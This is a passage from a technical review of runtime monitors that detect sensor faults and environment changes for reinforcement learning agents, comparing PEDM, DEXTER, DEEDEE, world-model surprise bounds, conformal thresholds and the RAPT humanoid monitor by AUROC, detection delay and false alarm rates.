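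Slow sensor drift is much harder for the monitor to detect, because a sensor that drifts a little at each step hardly affects any single prediction. In a separate set of tests, AUROC was close to 1 when random noise covered the observations, but only 0.57 for drifting sensors in the pole task and 0.65 in a simulated two-legged runner.

Transition models can also fail to detect that an agent has entered unfamiliar territory if each transition is still easy to predict, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) describe in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. If someone leaves a warehouse door open and the robot rolls out into the car park, its wheels may respond exactly as they did indoors. The transition model would then predict every step correctly, even though the policy has never had to deal with cars.

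The same paper tests an idea borrowed from physics, in which one model predicts each transition forwards, another predicts it backwards, and the difference between the two is the score. The backward model added nothing useful, and the paper recommends using the forward model alone. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps raised AUROC by 0.040 at the middle level of severity, whereas giving the models the action raised it by 0.010 across all levels. The small gain from including the action seems at odds with the pole-balancing result, but the tasks and changes were different, and an average over many changes can hide a large benefit on a few.

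Mittag and colleagues also found that scores often drift during a normal run, for instance because contacts late in a task are harder to predict, so they compare each score with its usual value at the same point in the run. This works for a task with a fixed beginning and end. A robot that works all day has no such reference points, so its designer would need another way to account for the phase of the task, such as whether the robot is loading, driving or braking.

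### Looking for patterns over time

A fault can disturb a sequence of transitions even when each transition looks plausible on its own. Nasvytis and colleagues built DEXTER to detect such faults by examining the last ten steps together. For each dimension of the observation, it computes statistics such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values, and passes them to an isolation forest. This algorithm repeatedly splits the training data at random and counts how many splits it takes to isolate a new point. Unusual points need fewer splits. The final score is the average over all dimensions.

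To compare the detectors DEXTER and PEDM, researchers added random noise to the agent's observations or to the environment's state throughout each run, and trained the policy with that noise. Partway through, they made the noise correlated over time while keeping its magnitude the same. This imitates a change from ordinary sensor jitter to a systematic error like a smudge on a lens. In the simplest version, the agent observed only the noise. When each noise value depended on the one before, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 and PEDM had 0.51. With a cumulative sum added to each detector, DEXTER took about 20 steps to raise the alarm and PEDM took 200, the limit of the test.

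The results reverse for sudden, severe changes. When Nasvytis and colleagues altered the strength of the actions in the pole task, PEDM with a cumulative sum detected the change in 1.7 steps and DEXTER in about 50. When they applied a strong outside force to the pole, PEDM needed 1.1 steps and DEXTER reached the limit of 200. DEXTER's features take time to change because most of the data in its window still comes from before the fault. It also treats each dimension separately and doesn't use the action, so it could miss a change in how one reading relates to another or to the action. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of monitor, which seems sensible because they fail in different ways.

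Their results call for caution because DEXTER had a higher AUROC for minor changes than for severe ones in nine of ten comparisons, and a working detector should show the opposite. They expected PEDM to do better on severe changes, but that doesn't explain why DEXTER did worse on them. The drift in normal scores may be the reason. The test compared steps late in a run with earlier steps of the same run, so a score that rises even without a change would look like detection. If so, the figures for minor changes are partly an artefact. The tests with correlated noise use the same kind of comparison, though there PEDM scored near chance and DEXTER usually improved as the noise grew stronger, at least when the noise affected the observations.

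A high AUROC doesn't ensure a prompt alarm either. On the reaching arm, PEDM's AUROC was at least 0.95 for four of the five severe changes, but for three of those four, the version with a cumulative sum took more than 190 steps on average to raise an alarm. The delay may be due to the threshold, which Nasvytis and colleagues set so that only 1% of normal runs should raise an alarm. Their version of the sum subtracts the average score but no slack, so normal runs can build up large sums, and the threshold has to be higher than almost all of them.

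### Comparing a world model with itself

Some agents already contain a model of what should happen next. DreamerV2, for example, first learns a world model from camera images and then trains its policy largely on the model's predictions. Zollicoffer and colleagues turn this world model into a monitor. Their method relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from another distribution $P$:

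$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z) \ln \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

Suppose a world model predicts a 50% chance that a door will be open, then raises this to 90% after processing the next image. The KL divergence of the prediction from the updated belief is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. If the prediction had also been 90%, the divergence would be zero, and if it had been 1%, about 3.8. KL divergence is never negative, but it isn't a true distance because swapping the two distributions usually changes the result, to 0.51 in the first example.

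DreamerV2 keeps a summary $h_t$ of everything so far and receives a new image $x_t$. It combines them into a compact description $z_t$ of the current situation, or more exactly a probability distribution over possible descriptions. The monitor computes this distribution from four different sets of inputs: the history and the image together, the history alone, the image alone (with an empty history $h_0$), and neither. The first is the best informed, so the monitor measures how far each of the other three is from it:

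$$S = D\big(p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

$$I = D\big(p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big)$$

$$N = D\big(p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0)\big)$$

$S$ is the surprise, the amount by which the image changed what the history had predicted. $I$ is the cost of ignoring the history, and $N$ the cost of ignoring everything. The monitor treats a step as normal as long as

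$$S \le N - I$$

and raises an alarm when the inequality fails.

The right-hand side measures how useful the image is by itself. Zollicoffer and colleagues start from the cross-entropy $H(P,Q) = -\sum P \ln Q$, which equals the entropy of $P$ plus $D(P\,\|\,Q)$. They take the cross-entropy without any input and subtract the cross-entropy with the image alone. Both contain the same entropy of $P$, which cancels and leaves

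$$N - I = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)}{p(z_t \mid h_0)}\right]$$

where the average is over the best-informed distribution. It is positive when the image on its own points towards the same description as the image and history together.

Training pushes $S$ towards zero because the world model's training objective penalises surprise. In a familiar environment, $S$ should therefore be small and well below the limit, $N - I$. Suppose $N = 3$, $I = 1$ and $S = 0.2$. The limit is 2, so the monitor raises no alarm. After a change, the history predicts the wrong thing and $S$ might rise to 2.5. The image may also have become hard to interpret without context, which raises $I$ to 2 and lowers the limit to 1. $S$ is then above the limit, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the image is so strange that it is worse than no input at all, the limit is negative and the monitor always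 raises an alarm, because $S$ can't be less than zero.

This argument gives a reason to expect that the inequality will usually hold, but it isn't a proof. Zollicoffer and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee that assumes training has reduced $S$ to exactly zero and the model matches the true environment. Under those assumptions, the inequality only requires the image to be informative on average. But zero surprise would mean that the history already predicts everything the image contributes. No model can achieve that where other people or chance events are involved, unless it ignores the image. Zollicoffer and colleagues also concede that the inequality could fail even when the environment hasn't changed, because KL divergence isn't a true distance.

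The bound therefore has to be tested empirically. Early in training, it flagged everything as novel. As the world model improved, surprise fell below the bound and stayed there in the normal environment.

### How the bound performed

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested it in three families of simulated environments: MiniGrid's small grid worlds, four Atari games, and four bodies from the DeepMind Control suite, such as a walker and a four-legged robot. They trained an agent normally, then changed the environment and measured how many steps detection took. They compared the method with RIQN, an older method that forecasts each feature and applies a cumulative sum, and PP-MARE, which compares the images that the world model reconstructs before and after it receives the real one. They tuned RIQN and PP-MARE separately for each environment.

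When nothing had changed, the bound's false alarm rate was at most 1% in every environment tested. RIQN's was 52% in MiniGrid and between 17% and 43% in the Atari games. These rates are probably per step, because the researchers recorded each step at which a monitor raised an alarm. If so, 1% is still high for a real machine. At ten steps a second, it would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average, though 1% is only an upper limit and the true rate may be much lower.

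The table gives a selection of the bound's results after a change.

| Environment | Change | Average delay (steps) | AUROC of the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Movement commands reversed | at most 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Atari Freeway | Cars become invisible | at most 0.01 | at least 0.99 |
| Atari SeaQuest | Gravity grows stronger | 45.8 | 0.95 |
| Atari Boxing | One of the agent's arms stops working | 52.6 | 0.71 |
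| Walker | Much more friction | 5.9 | at least 0.99 |
| Cart and pole | Joints much more damped | 25.0 | 0.77 |
| Four-legged robot | Joints slightly more damped | 89.8 | 0.51 |
| Four-legged robot | Joints much more damped | 112.9 | 0.51 |

The bound detected seven of the twelve Atari changes almost immediately, and most of these altered what was on the screen. The disabled arm and the stronger gravity altered how things moved. PP-MARE detected both in about half the time the bound took, although the bound was faster in most of the other games.

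The bound's clearest weakness was in detecting changes to damping, the resistance of a joint to movement. On the four-legged robot, its surprise score was no better than chance. A false alarm rate of 1% of steps would produce an alarm after 100 steps on average, so delays of 90 and 113 steps may not reflect detection at all. The rivals' AUROC was below 0.5, which suggests that the change was hard to detect with any of these methods. The experiments used camera images instead of joint readings, and damping may affect a limb's speed more than its appearance. For a real robot whose joints may stiffen, a designer would want to monitor the joint sensors as well.

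RIQN raised the alarm sooner than the bound in several of the control tasks, but its false alarm rate reached 68% in the cart-and-pole task. A monitor that often raises false alarms will soon raise one after a real change by chance, so RIQN's short delays in that task are weak evidence that it detects changes well.

With a transformer-based world model, the average delay in Freeway rose to between 3 and 13 steps, depending on how the environment changed. Diffusion-based world models generate images directly and lack the internal distributions that the bound requires, so Zollicoffer and colleagues used PP-MARE with those.

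They also checked whether a monitor could use the policy's own uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spreads probability over its actions. This uncertainty was only weakly related to the world model's surprise at every stage of training, which suggests it would be a poor signal for a monitor.

### When the monitor reacts to the wrong thing

A world model can only learn from the agent's experience, and a good policy repeats the same efficient route. In one MiniGrid test, the agent had learned to walk from the left side of a room, through a door, to a goal on the right. Looking back didn't help it reach the goal, so the world model had hardly any data on how the door looked from the right.

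Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal, so the agent stayed in the room after reaching it and eventually turned round. They counted only transitions involving the fake goal as novel, but the monitor also flagged the view back through the door, and its accuracy was 0.49. Accuracy rose to 0.91 when they trained a new agent from both sides of the room. Without this extra exploration, PP-MARE scored 0.46 and RIQN 0.21.

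It is debatable whether the first monitor was wrong. The view of the door was unfamiliar to the agent, and an operator may want to know when that happens. But an operator who investigates would find an ordinary door, and might take the next alarm less seriously. Developers can reduce such alarms by training the world model on more than the policy's preferred route, for instance by adding runs with unusual starting points. This helps only with unfamiliar parts of the normal environment that someone has thought to include.

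### Does the bound do without a threshold?

Zollicoffer and colleagues say a major advantage of their bound is that it has no threshold. They argue that setting one requires some idea of which changes will occur, and a novelty is by definition unanticipated. The claim is right in one sense, because the bound worked with the same rule in every environment, while the competing methods needed separate settings.

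But the rule still has a cut-off. It raises an alarm when $S - (N - I)$ is above zero, and the derivation doesn't show why zero is better than 0.5 or −0.5. The world model's design and training settings determine how large the three terms are, so some of the tuning now happens when those are chosen. The fixed cut-off is also a drawback for an operator who needs fewer false alarms. The operator could add a margin or wait for several violations in a row, but would then have to choose the size of the margin or the number of violations.

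The argument about foreknowledge is also overstated, because a designer can choose a threshold from normal runs alone, as Nasvytis and colleagues did when they set a target for false alarms. The designer needs to know about future changes only to work out how many of them the monitor will miss, and the bound doesn't provide that number either.

The experiments don't show whether the low false alarm rates come from the bound or simply from a good world model. Zollicoffer and colleagues calculated AUROC from the surprise $S$ alone, so those figures don't measure the effect of the moving limit on the other side of the inequality. Neither rival method uses the same surprise with a fixed threshold chosen from normal runs, which would have been the most informative comparison.

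Later work gives some evidence that a simple threshold can be enough. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a fixed threshold on a world model's prediction error, because the error stays almost flat once training is complete. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that surprise rises with sensor noise in driving and robot simulations. With several sensors, the agent can choose the combination that produces the least surprise. With a single sensor, it discards any observation whose reconstruction error reaches a threshold and acts on the world model's prediction instead.

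### What a conformal guarantee promises

Haider and colleagues tried setting the threshold at the largest score in five normal validation runs. This worked reasonably well for three tasks but missed too many changes in the fourth, where runs lasted 1,000 steps instead of 150 or 200. Longer runs contain more extreme scores, which raises the maximum and therefore the threshold.

Conformal prediction makes this relationship exact. The operator collects $n$ scores from normal operation, sorts them from lowest to highest, and chooses an acceptable false alarm rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 999 scores and $\alpha$ = 1%, that is the 990th. If the next normal score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, even if the model that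 produces them is poor, although a poor model will detect fewer changes.

The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. Successive steps of one run violate it because they resemble each other.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) make the more ambitious claim, in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, that their monitor will detect a chosen share, $1-\delta$, of out-of-distribution transitions. The monitor uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Given the current state, each network compresses the next state into a short code and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction tends to be poor for transitions that were rare in training, so the monitor is sensitive to unfamiliar states as well as to changed dynamics. This partly addresses the blind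 spot of ordinary transition models.

Prashant and colleagues calibrate the threshold entirely on runs in the training environment. These runs can be used to estimate how often normal errors exceed a threshold, but they contain no information about the errors that a future change will cause. As Prashant and colleagues describe the algorithm, it places the threshold low enough that only a share $\delta$ of normal errors fall below it. With $\delta$ = 5%, 95% of normal errors are above the threshold. If a change doesn't make errors smaller, at least 95% of the errors after the change will also be above it.

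So the guarantee can hold under that extra assumption, but a monitor that raised an alarm on a random 95% of steps would also meet it. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate. To reduce false alarms, their monitor raises an alarm only when the errors of all five networks exceed the threshold. This also reduces real detections. With $\delta$ = 5% for each network, the detection rate that calibration can guarantee falls from 95% to 75%, because each network may miss a different 5%.

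The monitor ranked transitions well, with an overall AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in four simulated tasks, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. But AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so these figures don't show whether the guarantee holds at any particular one.

The more common guarantee in robotics limits false alarms over a whole run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that records the highest score in each of many successful runs and sets the threshold from those maxima. This bounds the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) lets the threshold vary during the run to allow for normal drift in the scores. Whole-run guarantees avoid the problem of similar neighbouring steps because only whole runs need to be exchangeable.

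It matters whether a false alarm rate is per step or per run. A rate of 1% per step would almost certainly produce at least one false alarm in a run of 500 steps, whereas a rate of 1% per run would produce false alarms in only about one run in a hundred. The per-run rate is stricter and takes more data to guarantee. A developer needs at least 99 normal runs to guarantee 1% per run, and at least 999 to guarantee 0.1%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the small correction for limited data that the exact guarantee requires, so it treats its false alarm level as approximate.

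The guaranteed false alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score from 99 runs. The expected false alarm rate is 1% per run, but the threshold will be too low if those runs happened to have unusually low scores. About one in 20 monitors calibrated this way would raise false alarms in more than 3% of runs. The only way to reduce the spread in false alarm rates between monitors is to recalibrate with more data.

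According to Agia, the guarantee on a robot monitor's false alarm rate requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, with the robot's own policy in control. Updating the policy therefore requires a new calibration, even if the building hasn't changed. Harmless differences, such as lower winter sunlight, can also push the false alarm rate above the promised level. After a real change, the condition no longer holds, so the guarantee doesn't limit how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm or ensure that it raises one at all.

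## How quickly and reliably do monitors work in tests?

No guarantee limits how late an alarm can come, so the evidence on speed has to come from experiments. Researchers introduce a fault at a known step of a run and record the monitor's score at every step. They also run the monitor under normal conditions to count false alarms. They usually report an AUROC, a detection delay and a false alarm rate, but a monitor can do well on any one of these and still be useless.

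### What each measure leaves out

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of faulty steps a monitor flags against the share of normal steps it flags as the threshold varies. It therefore summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, although a deployed monitor uses only one.

Suppose a monitor's scores lie between 0 and 1 in normal operation, apart from a single spike to 10 during calibration, and between 2 and 5 after a fault. Its AUROC is almost 1. But if the designer sets the threshold at 10, the highest normal score, the monitor will never raise an alarm for this fault.

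A short detection delay can be just as misleading, since frequent false alarms make a monitor look fast. The average delay also depends on how researchers treat runs without an alarm. If they leave those runs out, a monitor that catches only the easy faults looks fast. If they instead count the rest of the run as the delay, a missed fault looks the same as one detected at the very end.

The rate of false alarms per step doesn't determine the rate per run, because false alarms often come in bursts. If 5% of normal steps trigger alarms but these steps all fall in one run out of twenty, the other nineteen runs have none.

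### Nine faults in a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, reports several of these measures side by side. They trained one policy to land a simulated spacecraft, fitted eight monitors to 30 normal runs, and tested nine faults with 20 runs each. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and the fault began at step 166, so a monitor had at most 334 steps to raise an alarm.

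Five of the faults were edits to recordings of normal runs, so the policy never had to react to them: random sensor noise, readings that dropped to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden shift in all readings, and readings that arrived up to ten steps late. The other four acted on the lander during the flight: a stuck engine command, larger movement at every step, larger movement only when the main engine fired, and movement that grew gradually over 200 steps.

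A monitor's scores can drift during a normal run, which distorts an AUROC that compares late steps with early ones. To remove this effect, Mittag and colleagues used what they call matched-time evaluation. They flew each run a second time with the same random seed and no fault, then compared step 300 of the faulty run with step 300 of the normal one.

The correction mattered most for a monitor based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54. On normal runs, it distinguished late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81, so most of its apparent skill came from detecting how far a run had progressed. The AUROC of PEDM, the transition-model ensemble, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. The correction can be used to evaluate monitors but not to run them on a deployed robot, which has no fault-free twin.

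The table gives averages over all nine faults. The last column is the share of normal steps a monitor would flag if its threshold were low enough to flag 95% of faulty steps.

| Monitor | What it scores | AUROC | Delay (steps, maximum 334) | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 | 38% |
| Time-series features | Statistics of a recent window | 0.839 | 49.2 | 38% |
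| Density estimate | Rarity of the current state | 0.730 | 163.1 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several models' predictions | 0.720 | 131.6 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 130.3 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 108.9 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | Separation of similar trajectories | 0.539 | 261.6 | 74% |
| Cumulative sum | Accumulated deviation | 0.495 | 145.5 | 81% |

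PEDM was the best at scoring steps after a fault above normal steps, but it was the slowest to raise an alarm. This was because Mittag and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest score in held-out normal runs, and many scores after a fault were clearly raised but still below it. When a fault made each step's movement 2.2 times as large, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 0.899 and 27 steps for the time-series monitor.

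The monitors' delays were measured at different false alarm rates, so they don't show that the time-series monitor is five times faster. Most of the other monitors had thresholds at a high percentile of normal scores, which is more lenient than the maximum. A fair comparison would give every monitor the same false alarm rate. *Scale or speed?* (2026), a study of changes in market volatility, does this by allowing each detector 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 false alarms per 1,000 observations. It tunes the detectors on one set of data, applies them once to another, and reports the false alarm rate they actually reached there.

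The hardest fault to detect was the one that changed the effect of a single action. PEDM was again the best monitor, but its AUROC was only 0.636 and it raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs. The cumulative sum was the fastest, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, so its alarms were probably false and came after the fault by coincidence. The time-series monitor's 73-step delay on late sensor readings may also reflect false alarms, because its AUROC there was only 0.53.

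This weakness is worrying in a real machine because a failing brake or a worn steering motor would produce this kind of fault. Late readings are hard to detect because each one looks normal but comes from an earlier moment.

By contrast, the time-series monitor detected noise, dropped readings and shuffled readings within a step on average, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Small changes were harder to detect than large ones. PEDM's AUROC fell to 0.61 when each step's movement grew by only 15%. All these figures come from one game and one policy, and Mittag and colleagues present them mainly to demonstrate the benchmark.

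### Faster alarms at a higher price

In their later study of transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each of six environments, including simulated walking robots and a simplified version of the game Breakout. PEDM raised the alarm after 12.5 steps on average, compared with 271.9 in their earlier study. The two studies used different environments, faults and alarm thresholds. In the later study, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so about 5% of normal steps triggered an alarm. At ten steps a second, that would be a false alarm every two seconds on average.

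An alarm that fired at random at this rate would take about 20 steps to detect a fault, so 12.5 steps is only about 7.5 steps faster than chance. The cumulative sum flagged the same share of normal steps but took 182.5 steps to detect a fault, probably because its alarms came in long bursts with long gaps between them. It works best on prediction errors that average close to zero, but here it accumulated deviations in the raw readings, which change throughout a normal run.

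In the study, adding a backward model to the forward model did not improve detection. In an extra comparison, the forward model alone, with the same calibration and smoothing, had an AUROC 0.002 higher than the combined monitor, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. The combined monitor had the highest average AUROC of the 15 monitors in the main comparison, 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM, and without the extra comparison its lead could easily have been attributed to the backward model.

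The combined monitor outperformed PEDM by the widest margin on the weakest faults, scoring 0.923 to PEDM's 0.827. Part of this advantage came from averaging the score over 20 steps, which also increased the detection delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2 at the middle level of severity.

The study also shows how much an evaluation method can inflate a result. In a pilot with one policy per environment and no matched-time correction, telling the models which action the agent had taken seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. In the full study, the gain was 0.01. Eight of the 15 monitors could distinguish late steps from early ones in runs without a fault.

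The choice of faults limits what the high scores show. Before testing any monitor, Mittag and colleagues excluded combinations of fault and environment in which they couldn't control the size of the effect. Doing this first protects against choosing faults that suit a favoured method. However, only four kinds of fault qualified in all six environments, and three of them were edits to recorded sensor readings. Late readings and changes to a single action, the two hardest faults in the lunar lander, each failed to qualify in four environments, so the main ranking left them out. Where they did qualify, results were uneven. The combined monitor scored about 0.68 on late readings, and no monitor exceeded 0.65 on the single-action fault in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

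### Two statistics instead of 794

A monitor also has to finish its calculation before the next step. DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics for each sensor. In the irreversibility study, it took a median of 18 milliseconds per step, and 117 milliseconds in the environment with the most inputs. A robot controller that runs 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds to complete each step, including any monitoring.

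Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two and kept the rest of the design. For each sensor, their monitor takes the last ten readings and computes their mean, which responds to a shift in level. It also computes how similar the latest reading $x_{10}$ is to the nine before it:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right)$$

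where $s$ and $\sigma$ are constants that set the sensitivity. If the readings barely change, $k$ is close to $s$; if the latest one jumps, $k$ falls towards zero. An isolation forest for each sensor then scores the pair of numbers. Training took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER.

The small monitor generally performed about as well as DEXTER, the larger one. When noise in the environment's state became correlated over time, the small monitor had a higher AUROC in ten of twelve tests. When the noise affected the observations instead, its AUROC was higher in six tests, equal in one and lower in five. Using either of its two statistics alone generally gave worse results, so the two seem to complement each other.

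DEEDEE is worse at detecting sudden changes in dynamics than Aljaafari and colleagues suggest in their summary, which says it matches or surpasses current detectors. On the four severe faults of the reaching arm that PEDM detected best, DEEDEE scored only 0.65 to 0.72. DEEDEE doesn't use the agent's action, so it can't check whether a command had its usual effect.

Some of the good scores are also open to doubt because they lack the matched-time correction. In a task where an arm pushes an object, DEEDEE scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on nine of the ten faults, with almost no difference between minor and severe versions, so it may have been responding to the arm's normal progress through the task. Mittag and colleagues found no such effect in DEXTER, but they used other environments. Aljaafari and colleagues judged the monitors by AUROC, which doesn't show how soon an alarm would come.

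### A monitor on a real humanoid

The experiments described so far took place in simulation. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called RAPT on a physical Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose policies they had trained by reinforcement learning. RAPT checks readings from the robot's own body, such as joint positions, 50 times a second. Each check takes about 1.6 of the 20 milliseconds available.

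Its neural network learns from a large number of normal runs in simulation. It compresses the recent history of readings into a short code and tries to reconstruct the current reading from it. For the walking task, it instead predicts the current reading from the previous one and the action. In both cases, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each sensor channel. The score for channel $i$ is the negative log-likelihood of the actual reading $o$:

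$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(o_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \ln \sigma_i^2\right) + \text{constant}$$

An error therefore adds more to the score in a channel that is normally steady. An error of 0.2 adds 2 if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but only 0.125 if $\sigma$ is 0.4.

RAPT raises an alarm if any single channel exceeds its highest calibration score by five standard deviations, or if the average over all channels exceeds its highest calibration score by three standard deviations. An optional check looks for readings outside their normal range. The single-channel rule is important because averaging dilutes local faults. If one channel out of 100 rises by 10, the average rises by only 0.1. In tests of RAPT, using the highest channel instead of the average improved detection more than any other design choice. DEXTER and DEEDEE both average over sensors, and Aljaafari and colleagues warn that this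 could lose information on machines with many sensors.

An engineer can set RAPT's thresholds from simulation or from a short run on the real robot. Thresholds from simulation reveal where the real robot differs from the simulated one, which helps with debugging. The researchers found badly tuned wrist controllers this way while setting up the robot. With thresholds from a real run, RAPT treats fixed differences between the real and simulated robots as normal and responds only to new ones.

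Munn and colleagues tested monitors in simulation on walking, throwing and two dances, with 15 kinds of fault. With false alarms limited to 0.5% of normal runs, RAPT caught 67% to 75% of the faulty runs, depending on the task. The strongest competitor, an older neural network called LSTM-VAE, caught 30% to 44%. Their AUROCs, 0.92 and 0.77, suggest a smaller gap because AUROC is little affected by the few highest normal scores, and performance at such a strict limit depends on those scores.

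The thresholds for the real robot came from three normal one-minute runs. Later recordings covered 15 more normal runs and 63 with something wrong, including pushes, collisions, added loads, motor failures, delays and sensor readings in the wrong order.

| Monitor | Faulty runs detected (of 63) | Normal runs with a false alarm (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
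| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation forest | 16 | 2 |

This is strong evidence that RAPT detects more than the three alternatives, which scored the same recordings. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. RAPT raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 32% per run. The runs lasted between one and ten minutes each, so they totaled at most two and a half hours. One false alarm in that time would mean three or more in an eight-hour shift. The false alarm came in a ten-minute run that the researchers deliberately made difficult, but a working robot would also have difficult periods.

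A fifth monitor, PatchAD, needed more data than many of the faulty runs contained, because safety stops had cut them short. On the 27 runs it could process, PatchAD detected 42% of the faults and RAPT with the range check detected 75%. RAPT detected 89% over all faulty runs, so it may be better at catching faults that quickly end a run than at catching subtler ones. The count of 56 doesn't distinguish an alarm before a fall from one during it. Munn and colleagues give the delays for each kind of fault in a supplement.

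RAPT can also help explain an alarm by calculating how much each earlier reading contributed to the final score, which indicates the joint or sensor involved and when the trouble began. A language model then chooses the likely cause from a list of 21, using a summary of these contributions, the joint movements, a description of the task and, if available, one camera image.

Munn and colleagues tried this on 16 real failures that had developed over time. With the image, the language model's first choice was right in 12 cases, and the right cause was among its first three choices in all 16. Without the image, these numbers fell to 10 and 14. The image helps distinguish, for example, contact with an obstacle from a motor that isn't responding properly. Guessing would put the right cause among the first three only about one time in seven. But the sample is small, and RAPT had already detected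 all 16 faults. The diagnosis comes after the event and plays no part in triggering the alarm. The researchers intend it as a hypothesis for a person to check.

The RAPT paper also acknowledges that its tests covered one robot over short periods, although half of the longer normal runs took place a day after calibration. Raising the thresholds would reduce false alarms but lead to later or missed detections. RAPT also offers no formal guarantee, and three calibration runs are far too few for a useful conformal guarantee.

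### Trading agents and the problem of normal markets

No trading study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to report both the detection delay and the false alarm rate of a monitor on a reinforcement learning agent. In the closest one, *FineFT*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained agents to trade cryptocurrency futures with five times leverage. They fitted a separate autoencoder to each of several kinds of market, such as rising or falling, and used it to judge whether recent conditions resembled that kind. If recent conditions resembled none of them closely enough, a cautious policy took over, which opened no new positions and closed the current one if it had lost more than 5%.

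In a six-month test on past Bitcoin prices, the system returned 77%, and its largest fall from a peak was 24%, compared with at least 43% for each of twelve other methods. This suggests that the caution was worthwhile, but profits and losses don't show how soon the monitor responded to a change or how often it intervened needlessly. The cautious policy was in control for most of the test, and more often as the data moved further from the training period. This may be because the market had become unfamiliar to the agents, or only because the monitor's baseline for normal data was out of date.

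These two explanations are hard to separate because markets are never stationary. Traders learn, copy each other and respond to news, so the size of ordinary price movements keeps changing. *An Interpretable Generative Framework for Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Financial Time Series* (2026) tested detectors on simulated data that contained no anomalies, with each detector set to flag 5% of observations. When volatility drifted gradually, two regression methods flagged 26% and 28%, and a neural network flagged 43%.

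A designer can update the definition of normal as the market changes, for instance by comparing today's price movements with a weighted average of recent ones. The cumulative sum in *Scale or speed?* works this way. But if the average adapts quickly, a harmful change soon counts as normal, and if it adapts slowly, ordinary drift triggers alarms. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) describes the same dilemma for systems that switch between trading policies. A slow classifier keeps an unsuitable policy after a change, while a fast one switches unnecessarily.

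It is not clear when a real market has changed. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026) tested detectors on the US Treasury market against a list of 26 dated events, such as the first interest-rate rise after the financial crisis, in December 2015. A detection counted as correct if it fell within 90 days of an event. The researchers judged each of the seven false alarms to be an early sign of a change or an escalation within an existing trend. One came in June 2019, when the Federal Reserve hinted at the rate cut it made in July. They may be right, but they made this judgement after seeing the alarms, and there is enough news to find a reason for an alarm on almost any date.

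Simulated markets avoid the problem because researchers decide when the change happens. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) changed the behaviour of an artificial market at step 300 of 500, and its monitor detected the change in all 810 trials. A monitor that often raised false alarms would also do well on that measure, since any alarm in the last 200 steps would count as a detection. The study therefore measured false alarms separately, over 100 normal steps. Unlike real markets, however, the artificial market was stable until the change.

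### Medical systems

Medicine has a similar gap, because work on reinforcement learning for treatment has concentrated on keeping the agent's choices safe rather than on detecting changes in the environment. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) predicts a simulated diabetic patient's blood sugar for the next 30 minutes, and reduces or rejects insulin doses that could make it fall too low. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) keeps a policy for treating sepsis within the range of conditions in its clinical data. Neither test measures how long a monitor would take to raise an alarm if a hospital changed its equipment or procedures.

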